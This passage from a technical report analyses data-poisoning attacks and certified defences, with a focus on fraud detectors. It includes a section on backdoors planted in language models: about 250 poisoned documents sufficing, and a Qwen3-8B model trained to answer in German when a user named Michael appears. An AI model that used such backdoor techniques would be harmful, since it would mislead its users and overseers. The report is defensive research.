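(target model's loss on clean data − rival model's loss on clean data) ÷ (most that one example can favour the target over the rival)

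Training will not select the attacker's target model if another model has a lower total loss. If the target's loss starts 600 units above another model's and each poisoned example can close that gap by at most 3 units, the attacker needs at least 200 examples. Comparing the target with more models may raise this minimum but cannot lower it.

Suya and colleagues tested how close an attack could come to the proven minimum number of poisoned examples. Using 15,682 records from the Adult data, they targeted a group of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly. Their attack repeatedly adds the example that most favours the target model over the current one. It needed 1,866 examples, about 12% of the clean training set, to reduce accuracy on the group to 0.5%. Any attack would have needed at least about 1,667 examples to produce the same model. On the digits 1 and 7, the attack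 used 1,737 examples, about twice the minimum of 874. Each minimum applies only to a specific model, and a different model might serve the attacker just as well and take fewer examples to reach.

The starting deficit also helps explain which groups are vulnerable. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* applies the same attack to many groups, stopping each time once the model misclassifies at least half of the target group. In artificial two-dimensional data, groups at the edge of a cluster were easy to attack, while one in the middle took more than 800 planted examples. A straight boundary that misclassifies a central group must also misclassify many of its neighbours, so the planted examples have to outweigh the neighbours' correct labels.

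The number of poisoning examples needed to attack a group varied widely across 2,736 groups in the Adult data. The clean model correctly classified all the low-income people who had never married and all the low-income divorced craft-repair workers, but attacking the first group took 1,490 examples and attacking the second took 281. Some groups were easier to attack because high-income people with the same attributes already shifted the model towards the attacker's goal. The number needed still differed considerably between groups of similar size with similar numbers of these high-income people.

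For a linear model, group size alone is therefore a weak predictor of how easy a group is to attack, even if it matters in the worst case. A fraud pattern that closely resembles honest shopping would probably be one of the easier targets, because honest payments with nearly the same features already push the model towards allowing it. All these experiments used linear support vector machines, and more flexible models may behave differently.

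### Certified defences

A certified defence changes the training method so that the owner can prove how many poisoned examples a particular prediction will withstand. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by training many models on separate portions of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

The owner computes a number, called a hash, from each training example and uses it to assign the example to a portion. The hash depends only on that example, so adding one example never moves another to a different portion. The owner then trains one model on each portion, with fixed random settings so that the same data always produce the same model. When a new payment arrives, every model classifies it, and the owner uses the most common answer.

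Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300 to block a payment. An inserted example enters one portion and can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 400 by 2. After 200 insertions the vote could be tied at 500 each, so the prediction withstands 200 or 199, depending on how the owner breaks ties. The general formula is

insertions tolerated = (winning votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

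with one vote subtracted from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. Deleting an example also counts as one change. Altering an example counts as two, because the old version leaves one portion and the new version may enter another. The proof holds for any content and any label, and it makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the examples.

This approach lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column below shows the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images stayed both correct and certified.

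| Training data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The guarantee covers up to 0.85% of the training set for digits but at most 0.018% for photographs. The highest possible certificate is half the number of models, so adding models raises it but also makes each model weaker. The photograph classifier did worse on both counts with 250 models than with 50.

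Results improve greatly if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images, ignoring their labels, and use only the labels in its own portion of the data. On the photographs, 1,000 such models reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels. A moderation filter facing false user reports would be in a similar position if the posts were trustworthy, but outsiders usually supply the posts too.

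These numbers may reflect a general limit. The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues summarize in their 2023 paper, is that the tolerable number of poisoned examples is proportional to N/n. N is the size of the data set, and n, which is usually unknown, is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs to get a given input right. Voting has the same structure, because each portion of the data needs about n examples to produce a useful vote, so N examples make about N/n portions.

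Certificates are weakest for the payments this report is most concerned with. A payment near the boundary might split the vote 520 to 480, and the certificate would then cover only about 20 insertions. Rare fraud patterns may be missing from many models' training data. If the owner divides a million payments among 1,000 models, the pattern with 1,000 examples supplies an average of one per model, and about 37% of the models get none. Most of the 1,000 models might vote to allow a payment that fits the pattern, and the certificate would then guarantee that poisoning cannot change a wrong answer. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) also guarantees that the certified prediction is correct, as long as the attacker stays within a stated limit. This stronger guarantee covers only part of the input space and relies on assumptions about the true rule that a fraud team would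 find hard to check.

Recent work tries to certify ordinary training without splitting the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework for unmodified training that certifies every prediction an attacker could not change (completeness) and no others (soundness). *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) combines certificates for poisoning, differential privacy and the removal of individual records in one framework. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) addresses backdoors.

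Exact answers are hard to compute even for simple models. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only change labels and wants to alter one prediction. It proves that finding the smallest number of label changes needed is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast on every large case. The paper's method instead computes lower and upper bounds on that number. The classifier's owner could act on the lower bound, since the prediction is safe against any smaller number of changes.

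### What the proofs leave open

Kearns and Li's lower bound on error shows that some distribution is this bad, but an owner cannot use it to tell whether the service's own data are. Their guarantee in the owner's favour assumes that genuine examples keep coming from the same distribution and that the model is later used on that distribution. Fraudsters who change tactics break this assumption even if they don't poison the training data.

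Most of these results also treat the clean data as fixed. Suya and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that they do not consider data arriving in a stream. Kloft and Laskov's proofs about gradual shifting cover repeated updates, but for a detector that uses no labels. A voting certificate remains valid even if the attacker watches each retrained model before choosing the next example, because the proof covers any choice. The tolerance applies to the total number of planted examples in the current training set. An attacker who adds 10 a day will reach a tolerance of 200 in 20 days. If the owner trains on the last 30 days of data, the training set can come to hold up to 300.

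Retraining also lets the attacker's examples change the genuine data. Suppose 50 planted examples flip the vote on payments that had narrow margins, and the new model blocks payments from 2,000 honest customers. Those payments never settle, so they drop out of the next training set or enter it with the wrong label. Although the attacker submitted only 50 examples, the next set differs by at least 2,050 from the one the service would have collected without the attack, so a certificate for 200 changes no longer covers the difference.

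## Experiments on benchmark classifiers

In 2012, Biggio and colleagues measured how much one planted example can harm a classifier trained on a small dataset. They trained a support vector machine on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, and added one image altered by a search that aimed to increase the classifier's error. In sample runs on three pairs of digits, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. In one run, the search started with a 7 labelled "1" and straightened its lower part until it looked partly like a 1. The altered image increased the error far more than the original mislabelled 7.

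The attacker knew the other 100 images and could choose the label. Biggio and colleagues called this control over labels an important practical limitation, because spam filters, for instance, take their labels from users. Their results also varied widely between random samples of images.

Costa and colleagues describe some later work. In 2015, Xiao and colleagues attacked methods that choose which measurements a model uses, and severely compromised them in tests on malicious PDF files. In 2021, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the model's owner reset the regularization strength after the data was poisoned, and the chosen strength rose with the amount of poison. Stronger regularization counters some of the instability the attacker causes, but it also shrinks the weights towards zero, so the model makes less use of every measurement.

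### Damage across eight data sets

Costa and colleagues tested their own attack on logistic regression with eight data sets. The attacker knew all the clean training data and added 5% to 20% as many poisoned examples, which then made up 4.8% to 16.7% of the combined training data. The poisoned examples were split evenly between the two labels, and nobody checked whether the labels fitted the features. The table shows the average loss of accuracy over five random splits of the data.

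| Data set | Points of accuracy lost, 5% added | Points of accuracy lost, 20% added |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, spam or not | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Universities, two types | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Banknotes, genuine or forged | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Shoppers' choice of brand | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Radar signals | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Glass fragments | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Breast tumours | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Stock market, up or down | 1.2 | 0.3 |

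The stock market figures do not show resistance to poisoning, because the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time and its accuracy could hardly fall. Accuracy also understates the damage on the university data, where a model can be right 73% of the time by always predicting the more common class, without telling the classes apart. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predictions and true classes, is zero for such a model. The coefficient fell close to zero once the attacker had added 15% poisoned data to the university set, and at 10% for the spam set.

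Costa and colleagues suggest that some data sets suffer more because of how widely the clean model separates their examples and how much room the attacker has for unusual combinations of features. These factors resemble the two ratios that Suya and colleagues compared, but Costa and colleagues did not test either. Their attack, which may not be the strongest possible, took less than a second to compute on every data set except the spam emails, where it took at most about a minute.

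### One copy with the wrong label

An attacker who wants a single payment to pass may need far fewer examples. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested the simplest version of such an attack on 30 data sets. The attacker copies an input that the model will later classify and adds the copy to the data with the wrong label.

The main targets were two tabular foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN, which their developers train in advance, mostly on artificial tables. To classify a new row, the model uses a set of labelled rows, called its context, without any training on the task. Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned data: a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees; CatBoost, which builds 1,000 small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it; and a logistic regression.

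Each context held at most 2,400 rows, and one to five copies replaced randomly chosen rows. The attacker had to know the target's features in advance but did not need to know anything about the model. The table shows the share of correct predictions that the copies flipped, averaged over the data sets.

| Mislabelled copies | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
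| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Five copies never made up more than 1.2% of the context. The foundation models' performance on all other rows hardly changed.

Alparslan then repeated every attack with the same copies in the same places, but with their true labels. Only one prediction flipped across all five models, all 30 data sets and every number of copies. The original attack adds exact duplicates of the target and gives them false labels. The duplicates alone might change a model's predictions, for instance by giving one row too much weight. This control rules that out, so the false labels must cause the flips.

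A single correctly labelled copy corrected 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's. A fraudster therefore gains nothing by repeating a payment already recorded as fraud. For the attack to work, the first payment has to go undisputed, or someone with access to the records has to enter the wrong outcome.

### Why the type of model matters

The random forest's result follows from how it trains. Each tree learns from a random sample drawn with replacement, and any given row appears in about 63% of such samples, however large the data set is. The tree keeps splitting its data until every box contains only one label. The target has the same features as the copy, so it lands in the same box, and every tree that drew the copy gives the wrong answer, which makes about 63 of the 100 votes wrong. Only a genuine duplicate of the target with the true label can reliably prevent this, because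 no split can separate it from the copy. All 16 targets that the random forest still classified correctly after one copy had such a duplicate.

TabPFN also predicts by a weighted vote among the rows in its context. When one copy flipped a prediction, it held only 31% of the weight on average. But it also made genuine rows from the wrong class look more relevant to the target, which raised their share from 11% to 45%. Together, the copy and these rows outvoted the rows with the true label. With three copies, the copies held 72% of the weight and could usually flip the prediction on their own.

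Logistic regression resisted this attack because, like the nearest-mean classifier described earlier, it fits one boundary to all the data. One copy changed the estimated probability of the wrong label by a median of 0.003. This resistance doesn't extend to other attacks. Alparslan used the same collections of spam emails and banknotes as Costa and colleagues. On the banknotes, Alparslan's five copies flipped none of the logistic regression's predictions, whereas the attack by Costa and colleagues lowered its accuracy by 13 points with about 21 planted examples. On the spam emails, five copies flipped 11% of predictions, whereas Costa and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy by 26 points with about 69 optimized examples.

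Logistic regression also did badly on a sample of credit card payments, where five copies flipped 56% of its correct predictions. The training data contained only four frauds, so five honest payments labelled "fraud" would outnumber them. That probably explains the result, although a rare class did not always make the model vulnerable. On satellite data about diseased trees, where the smaller class made up 5% of the rows, five copies flipped none of its correct predictions.

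Alparslan ran all models at their default settings and notes that stronger regularization might protect the trained ones. The attacker was also able to overwrite existing rows, which a customer of a payment service cannot do. Since the copies replaced so few rows, chosen at random, adding the copies without replacing any rows would probably give similar results.

The foundation models differ from the others mainly in how soon poisoned data can affect them. Some data platforms let them read their context directly from a table that people are still updating. A false row then affects the next prediction without retraining, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

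### Poison with correct labels

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues tested what an attacker can do without controlling any labels. Their attack, StingRay, starts with genuine examples of the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. It adds some of the target's features to these examples while keeping them similar to the originals, and discards any that would do too much damage to other predictions. They tested StingRay on four applications, first with an attacker who knew everything about the model.

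| Application | Planted or altered examples, on average | Attacks that succeeded | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in photographs | 16 | 70% | 97% |
| Detecting Android malware | 77 | 50% | 99% |
| Predicting which organizations will suffer a data breach | 18 | 34% | 98% |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 7 | 6% | 100% |

The malware test supports the assumption that such examples can get the labels the attack needs. Suciu and colleagues built working apps with the planned features and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. When the original app was still classed as harmless, 89% of the altered versions were too. The attack on the malware detector could use at most 425 apps, 0.5% of the training set, and most failed attempts failed because they reached this limit.

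Measurements that outsiders cannot change helped protect the two prediction systems. The system for software flaws combines messages on Twitter with public databases. An attacker can post messages about a flaw but cannot alter its database entry or add a new one, and only 6% of attacks worked. In the data breach system, the attack success rate fell from 63% to 5% when the attacker could change fewer of the measurements that track an organization's behaviour over time.

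### From the surrogate to the target

Suciu and colleagues also tested attackers who had to plan their attacks using a surrogate model, and measured how often those attacks worked on the surrogate and on the real malware detector.

| What the attacker lacked | Worked on the surrogate | Worked on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
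| The detector's training apps (8,514 others used instead) | 53% | 21% |
| Knowledge of 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knowledge of 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| The ability to change about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

Hiding the algorithm from the attacker helped the detector only a little, but hiding features almost stopped the attack. Hiding features also misled the attacker, because the attack looked most successful on the surrogate with the fewest features. An attacker without feedback from the detector would not have discovered the error.

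With photographs, by contrast, hiding the outer 39% of each image from the attacker lowered the success rate only from 70% to 63%. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the edges of a photograph contain less of what makes it distinctive. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change even increased the success rate, because smaller alterations did less damage to other predictions. Fraud detectors are probably more like the malware detector, since they use many features that customers never see, but neither experiment included one.

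Alparslan's results also show that a surrogate model can mislead the attacker about which data sets are vulnerable. With one mislabelled copy, TabICL and TabPFN were vulnerable on largely the same data sets, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. One copy flipped about as many predictions in CatBoost as in TabICL, but CatBoost's rank correlations with TabICL and TabPFN were only 0.10 and 0.21. On a set of astronomical measurements, one copy flipped 59% of CatBoost's correct predictions and none of TabICL's or TabPFN's, so an attacker who used CatBoost as a surrogate would have wrongly expected the attack to work. Three copies flipped every prediction on that data set in all three models, so the attacker could have solved the problem by adding more copies.

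### When the test conditions change

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on details of the test, and that existing attacks may not work in realistic settings. The paper also introduced standard benchmarks for fairer comparisons.

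In the study by Suciu and colleagues, 16 poisoned photographs among 50,000 would be a share of 0.03%. But the attack updated a network that had already been trained, using small batches in which between an eighth and all of the images were poisoned. Suciu and colleagues kept whichever proportion worked best. The same 16 images might have a much smaller effect if a service mixed them into a full training run.

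The two 2026 studies that use the same spam and banknote data differ in the attacker's goal, the scaling of the features and the number of planted examples. Their results show that logistic regression can fail under one attack and withstand another, but not how much each of these conditions contributes to the difference.

The amount of clean data is another such condition, and adding more does not always weaken the attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They poisoned the training set with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". The set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the network classified only 9.8% of other images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" when the patch was added. Adding 9,000 clean images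 of 0 to 4 to the training set raised that figure to 60.5%, even though it reduced the poisoned share from 20% to about 4%.

Before the clean images were added, every 0 to 4 in the new data had both a patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to predict the label from the shape of the digit. With clean 0s to 4s in the data, only the patch predicted the label. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the effect depends on which clean data the owner adds. The clean data changed how far the backdoor spread to other digits, but the patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra images.

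### Whether the share or the number counts

A logistic regression shows when an attacker needs a fixed number of examples and when a fixed share. Suppose the attacker plants k frauds that carry a trigger found nowhere in the clean data, and all of them enter the training set as "allowed". The trigger has its own weight v, and the other weights stay fixed. Clean examples exert no pull on v because none of them contains the trigger. The balance equation therefore includes only the planted examples and the regularization term:

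k p + 2λv = 0

If these frauds have a score of s without the trigger, they reach the boundary when v = −s and p = 0.5. Substituting these values gives

k = 4λs

When λ = 0.5 and a fraudulent payment has s = 3, which the model rates as 95% likely to be fraud, the attacker needs six planted examples to reach the boundary and a seventh to cross it. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so six planted examples would have the same effect among a thousand clean payments as among a billion.

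This holds only if λ stays the same as the data grow. Costa and colleagues point out that a fixed λ becomes weaker relative to the average loss per example. Some owners instead average the loss over all N examples and give the penalty a fixed weight μ. This is equivalent to setting λ = μN, so the attacker needs k = 4μsN examples, which is a constant share of the data if the trigger and model stay the same.

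Moving a boundary among ordinary payments is different because clean examples counteract the planted ones, as in the earlier example of payments from a new region. Doubling the genuine payments roughly doubles the number of planted payments the attacker needs for the same shift. The effect depends on the planted payments' share of similar examples, which can be far higher than their share of the whole data set.

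Two older studies made use of this. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2021) set the number of planted examples in proportion to the size of the group under attack, although group size later proved a weak guide for linear models. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server combines the results. The attack used inputs that hardly anyone else would supply. In one test, the attacker's devices labelled photographs of one airline's planes as trucks. Few honest devices had such photographs, so the clean data did little to contradict the label.

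Alparslan's experiment shows that correctly labelled duplicates can counteract mislabelled copies. In the original data, 17 targets had at least one genuine duplicate with the true label. Adding one mislabelled copy flipped none of these targets in either foundation model. No target that five mislabelled copies flipped had more than three genuine duplicates.

The best-known evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from language models. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary, about 250 poisoned documents were enough in every case, regardless of the amount of clean data. The attack therefore still worked when the poisoned share of the training data was smaller.

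Shifting a fraud detector may take more than 250 payments. The language models learned a response to a trigger, and ordinary text gave them almost no evidence about what that trigger should mean. An attacker who wants a detector to allow first purchases from a busy region has to counteract thousands of genuine examples with correct labels. The two results can both be right because clean data counteract an attack on common cases but have little effect on one that uses a rare trigger. An attacker who can attach a rare mark to each purchase is closer to the language-model case, at least if the detector measures that mark.

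Clarke and colleagues found a similar minimum number of poisoned examples when they fine-tuned language models, which means training an existing model further on new data. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. An ordinary copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael. With those 100,000 clean lists, it needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor at all.

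Their simplified model of the effect treats it as a regression with one feature for the task, here writing lists of numbers, and another for the trigger, the name Michael. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c reflect how strongly regularization holds back the task and trigger features. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. With unlimited clean data the last term disappears, leaving 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. For 500 of them, the limit is 25%.

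The formula leaves out an effect of training that makes the poisoned share of the data matter, so a fixed number of poisoned examples is not always enough, even for a backdoor. Models usually learn from small batches of examples, and when Clarke and colleagues diluted the poison until the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, the backdoor weakened again. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on training language models from human preferences, in which a backdoor meant to work on any prompt failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

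## Simulated attacks on bank and payment fraud detection

A fraudster who has broken into someone's bank account cannot directly set a training example's measurements, as the attacker could in most of the benchmark experiments, or choose its label, as the attacker could in many of them. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) used recorded transfers from an Italian bank to simulate what such a fraudster could still achieve. The team, at the Politecnico di Milano, believed it was the first to study poisoning in fraud detection.

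### What a bank's attacker can change

A transfer has only a few raw fields, such as the amount, the time, the receiving account and the network connection. The detector relies mostly on features that the bank calculates from these fields and the customer's past payments, such as the total the customer has sent to the same account in the past 30 days, or the difference between the transfer's amount and the customer's recent average. Paladini and colleagues calculated 174 features and kept 30 to 34 for each detector. Their attacker controls only the amount, the timing and the number of payments.

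An attacker can fool an image classifier by calculating how each pixel should change and then changing it. A bank fraud detector uses features calculated from payments, so a fraudster might work out which feature values would fool it and find that no possible series of payments produces them. Each payment also changes the features of the next one. After a transfer of €500 to a new account, the account is no longer new and the customer's total for the day is €500 higher. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, identified these calculated features as the reason conventional attack methods are hard to apply to banks.

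Biarese (2023) tried some of those methods anyway in *AdvBench*, a master's thesis from the same university. Four of them follow a model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to an input alter the output most. Attackers using these four stole far less than attackers using methods that rely only on whether a surrogate model accepts or rejects a payment, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. Biarese attributes the difference to the surrogates used for the gradient methods, which were less precise.

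The bank also controls the labels. In the Milan simulation, a payment that the detector accepts enters the training set as legitimate, and the attacker has no other way to plant an example. Every planted payment must therefore start on the "allowed" side of the boundary, which limits how much it can change the model, as the influence formula showed. Planted payments also have to resemble the customer's normal behaviour, so a filter for unusual training examples will catch few of them.

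### How the simulation worked

The main data set contains 475,767 transfers that about 58,500 customers made between October 2014 and February 2015. About 4,800 of the transfers, or 1%, are frauds. Only about 600 of these are real, and a program that banking experts had checked generated the rest. The attacker trained a surrogate model on a second data set, recorded at the same bank in 2012 and 2013, in which all the frauds are artificial.

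Paladini and colleagues built six detectors. Five used one model each, which was logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, a random forest or XGBoost. Like CatBoost, XGBoost builds its decision trees in sequence. The sixth detector, which they call the active learning system, combined the random forest with a second model that flags unusual payments without using labels. They retrained every detector weekly or every two weeks and gave recent payments more weight than older ones.

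In each run, the attacker targeted 30 randomly chosen customers for up to two months. The attacker studied a victim's past payments, drafted fraudulent payments that resembled them and submitted the ones that the surrogate model accepted. If the detector also accepted these payments, they were added to the training set, and the attacker tried to steal more after the next retraining. If the detector flagged a payment, the bank put the account on hold and the attack on that customer ended.

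The attacker had one of three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knew everything and could use an exact copy of the detector as the surrogate. A gray-box attacker knew the detector's features and its retraining schedule, and had some of the victims' past payments. A black-box attacker had only the past payments. Paladini and colleagues tested each level with three strategies, from conservative to greedy, and averaged the results of three runs for each combination.

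### How much the attacker stole

With limited knowledge (gray-box or black-box), the attacker stole on average between €41,995 and €388,342 in total from the 30 victims, depending on the detector and the strategy. The detectors eventually protected between 53% and 91% of the victims, but often only after the attacker had taken money. With full knowledge, the attacker avoided detection entirely and stole up to €1,029,231, or about €34,000 per victim.

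The results in the table are averages over the three strategies, for detectors that were retrained every two weeks. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate payments that each detector flagged in a test without an attack.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Stolen, limited knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning system | 9.4% | 86% | €55,000 | €274,000 |
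| Random forest | 7.3% | 87% | €68,000 | €294,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 70% | €172,000 | €424,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 62% | €286,000 | €673,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 66% | €272,000 | €502,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 60% | €271,000 | €920,000 |

Paladini and colleagues point out that the type of model, its features and its settings may contribute to these differences. Part of the differences may have a simpler explanation, because the two detectors that lost least also flagged the most legitimate payments. A detector that flags more payments of every kind will catch more of the attacker's payments, whether or not it resists poisoning.

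All six rates are far above the 0.1% that Stripe reports for Radar. A bank with 10,000 legitimate transfers a day would get between 440 and 940 false alarms daily. Paladini and colleagues accepted these rates because they chose models that rarely missed fraud, and they note that detectors that flag transfers this readily are the hardest to attack. A bank that tolerated fewer false alarms might therefore lose more money.

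Knowing the detector's features and schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage over knowing neither. In the malware test by Suciu and colleagues, by contrast, hiding features from the attacker almost stopped the attack. Although described as black-box, the attacker in Milan calculated features from past payments in the same way as the bank and trained the surrogate on the bank's earlier payments. Paladini and colleagues list the shared origin of the data as a limitation.

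### How few payments the attacker planted

The study also reports a "poisoning rate", the planted payments as a share of all payments, in a row marked 10⁻⁴ with entries such as 165.32%. The unit must be ten-thousandths of a percent, because the entries rise in steps of about 0.70, which in that unit is one third of a payment out of 475,767, the smallest possible step in an average of three runs. The entry therefore means about 0.0165% of all payments, or about 79 frauds. If the unit were hundredths of a percent, it would mean 1.65%, or nearly 7,900 frauds averaging about €30 each.

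The entry therefore means 0.0165%, or about 79 frauds averaging roughly €3,000. The average number of planted payments ranged from 55 to 114 in the attacks with limited knowledge and from 99 to 203 in those with full knowledge. Planted payments made up a far smaller share of the training data than planted examples did in most of the benchmark experiments, which raises the question of whether they moved the boundary at all.

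### An attacker with more control

In another Milan master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura (2022) gave the attacker control over more fields, including the network address, the receiving account and whether a text message confirmed the payment. The attacker could not freely choose the receiving account's country. Ventura attacked eight detectors with data from the same two periods and targeted 15 customers at a time.

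Against detectors that retrained every two weeks, an attacker with full knowledge and a conservative strategy stole between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy. The attacker stole only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious. The one field the attacker could not control may explain much of this gap, although only 4 of the 15 victims mainly sent money abroad.

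These detectors did very well in ordinary tests. The best one caught 2,311 of 2,323 frauds and flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate payments. But a program generated nearly all the test frauds, so the test mainly showed that the detector recognized that program's frauds. The attacker's payments followed different rules from the program's.

### How much of the loss came from poisoning

Biarese also counts every successful evasion of a periodically retrained detector as a poisoning attack. Each evasion does add a false label to the training data, but that label may barely move the detector's decision boundary, and the attacker may gain nothing from the change.

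Paladini and colleagues found that the amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week when the attacker had limited knowledge. They interpret such growth as the detector becoming accustomed to the attacker. But their simulated attacker is designed to try for more after each success, so the amounts would also grow against a detector that never retrained, as long as the payments kept passing. The study didn't test a fixed detector, so its results don't distinguish a shift in the detector's decision boundary from repeated evasion.

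An attacker can also exploit a customer's payment history without the detector being retrained. Suppose a customer has made four payments averaging €1,000, and the detector accepts anything up to €1,000 above the average. The attacker sends €2,000. This raises the average to €1,200, so the next payment can be €2,200 and the one after that almost €2,370. The detector's rule stays the same, but each of these payments raises the average it uses.

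The Milan detectors calculate their features from payments they previously accepted, including the attacker's. Only logistic regression and the support vector machine used the gap between a payment and the customer's 30-day average, and these two lost the most to an attacker with full knowledge. They are also the only linear models among the six, which could equally explain the result.

The boundary probably moved little, because only about 100 planted payments joined more than 470,000 legitimate ones. If the false alarm rates in the table also hold for the training data, between 20,000 and 44,000 of those legitimate payments were already on the "fraud" side of the boundary with the label "legitimate". Another hundred near the boundary would add little to their effect. The extra weight on recent payments makes little difference, because a four-month-old payment still counted about half as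 much as a new one.

A model that treats small regions of the data separately could still have learned from a few examples. One mislabelled copy usually fooled Alparslan's random forest, whose trees kept splitting the data until every region contained a single label. The Milan random forest allowed at most five successive splits, so each tree divided hundreds of thousands of payments into no more than 32 regions. A handful of planted payments would rarely change the prediction for a region that large.

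The timing of the detections also suggests that most of the attacker's failures were failures of plain evasion. With limited knowledge and retraining every two weeks, the median detection came less than 14 days into the attack in 34 of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and knowledge. This was before the first retraining could have changed the detector. For the support vector machine, the median detection came within five days.

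Attackers who used the conservative strategy, building up slowly, stole the most in only 1 of 18 comparisons over two months. They might eventually overtake attackers who took large sums at once if each retraining made the detector noticeably more tolerant, so a longer simulation might have favoured the strategy more.

### What the retraining schedule adds

Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference in most attacks. An attacker who knew the schedule could try to steal more after each retraining, so weekly retraining allowed up to eight rounds in two months instead of four. If retraining on the planted payments had caused most of the losses, the extra rounds should have clearly increased them.

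This is only weak evidence against a poisoning effect. Extra rounds also give the detector more chances to catch the attacker, and weekly retraining brings in new genuine payments sooner. The results are also noisy. When Paladini and colleagues added an existing defence that brought no consistent benefit, the change in average losses ranged from a 32% fall to a 46% rise. They attribute these swings to the choice of victims, so a moderate effect of the retraining schedule could easily have been missed.

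The neural network was an exception. With full knowledge, the attacker stole between €728,843 and €913,697 when the network was retrained weekly, and between €461,355 and €555,422 when it was retrained every two weeks. More frequent retraining may have made the network easier to poison, but different victims may account for much of the difference, since the runs with the ineffective defence averaged almost €700,000 on the two-week schedule.

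Ventura's results suggest that the attacker's own pace matters. The black-box attacker, who did not know the schedule, did better than the gray-box attacker. Ventura attributes this to updating the surrogate weekly, which sped up the attack. If that is right, an attacker can benefit from moving faster even if the detector does not retrain more often.

A simulation could measure these effects separately by attacking the same victims under four conditions.

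| Does the detector retrain? | Do accepted frauds enter the customer's history? | Do accepted frauds enter the training set? | What the change from the row above would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Starting point: evasion alone |
| No | Yes | No | The effect of a changed history |
| Yes | Yes | No | The effect of ordinary retraining |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The effect of poisoning |

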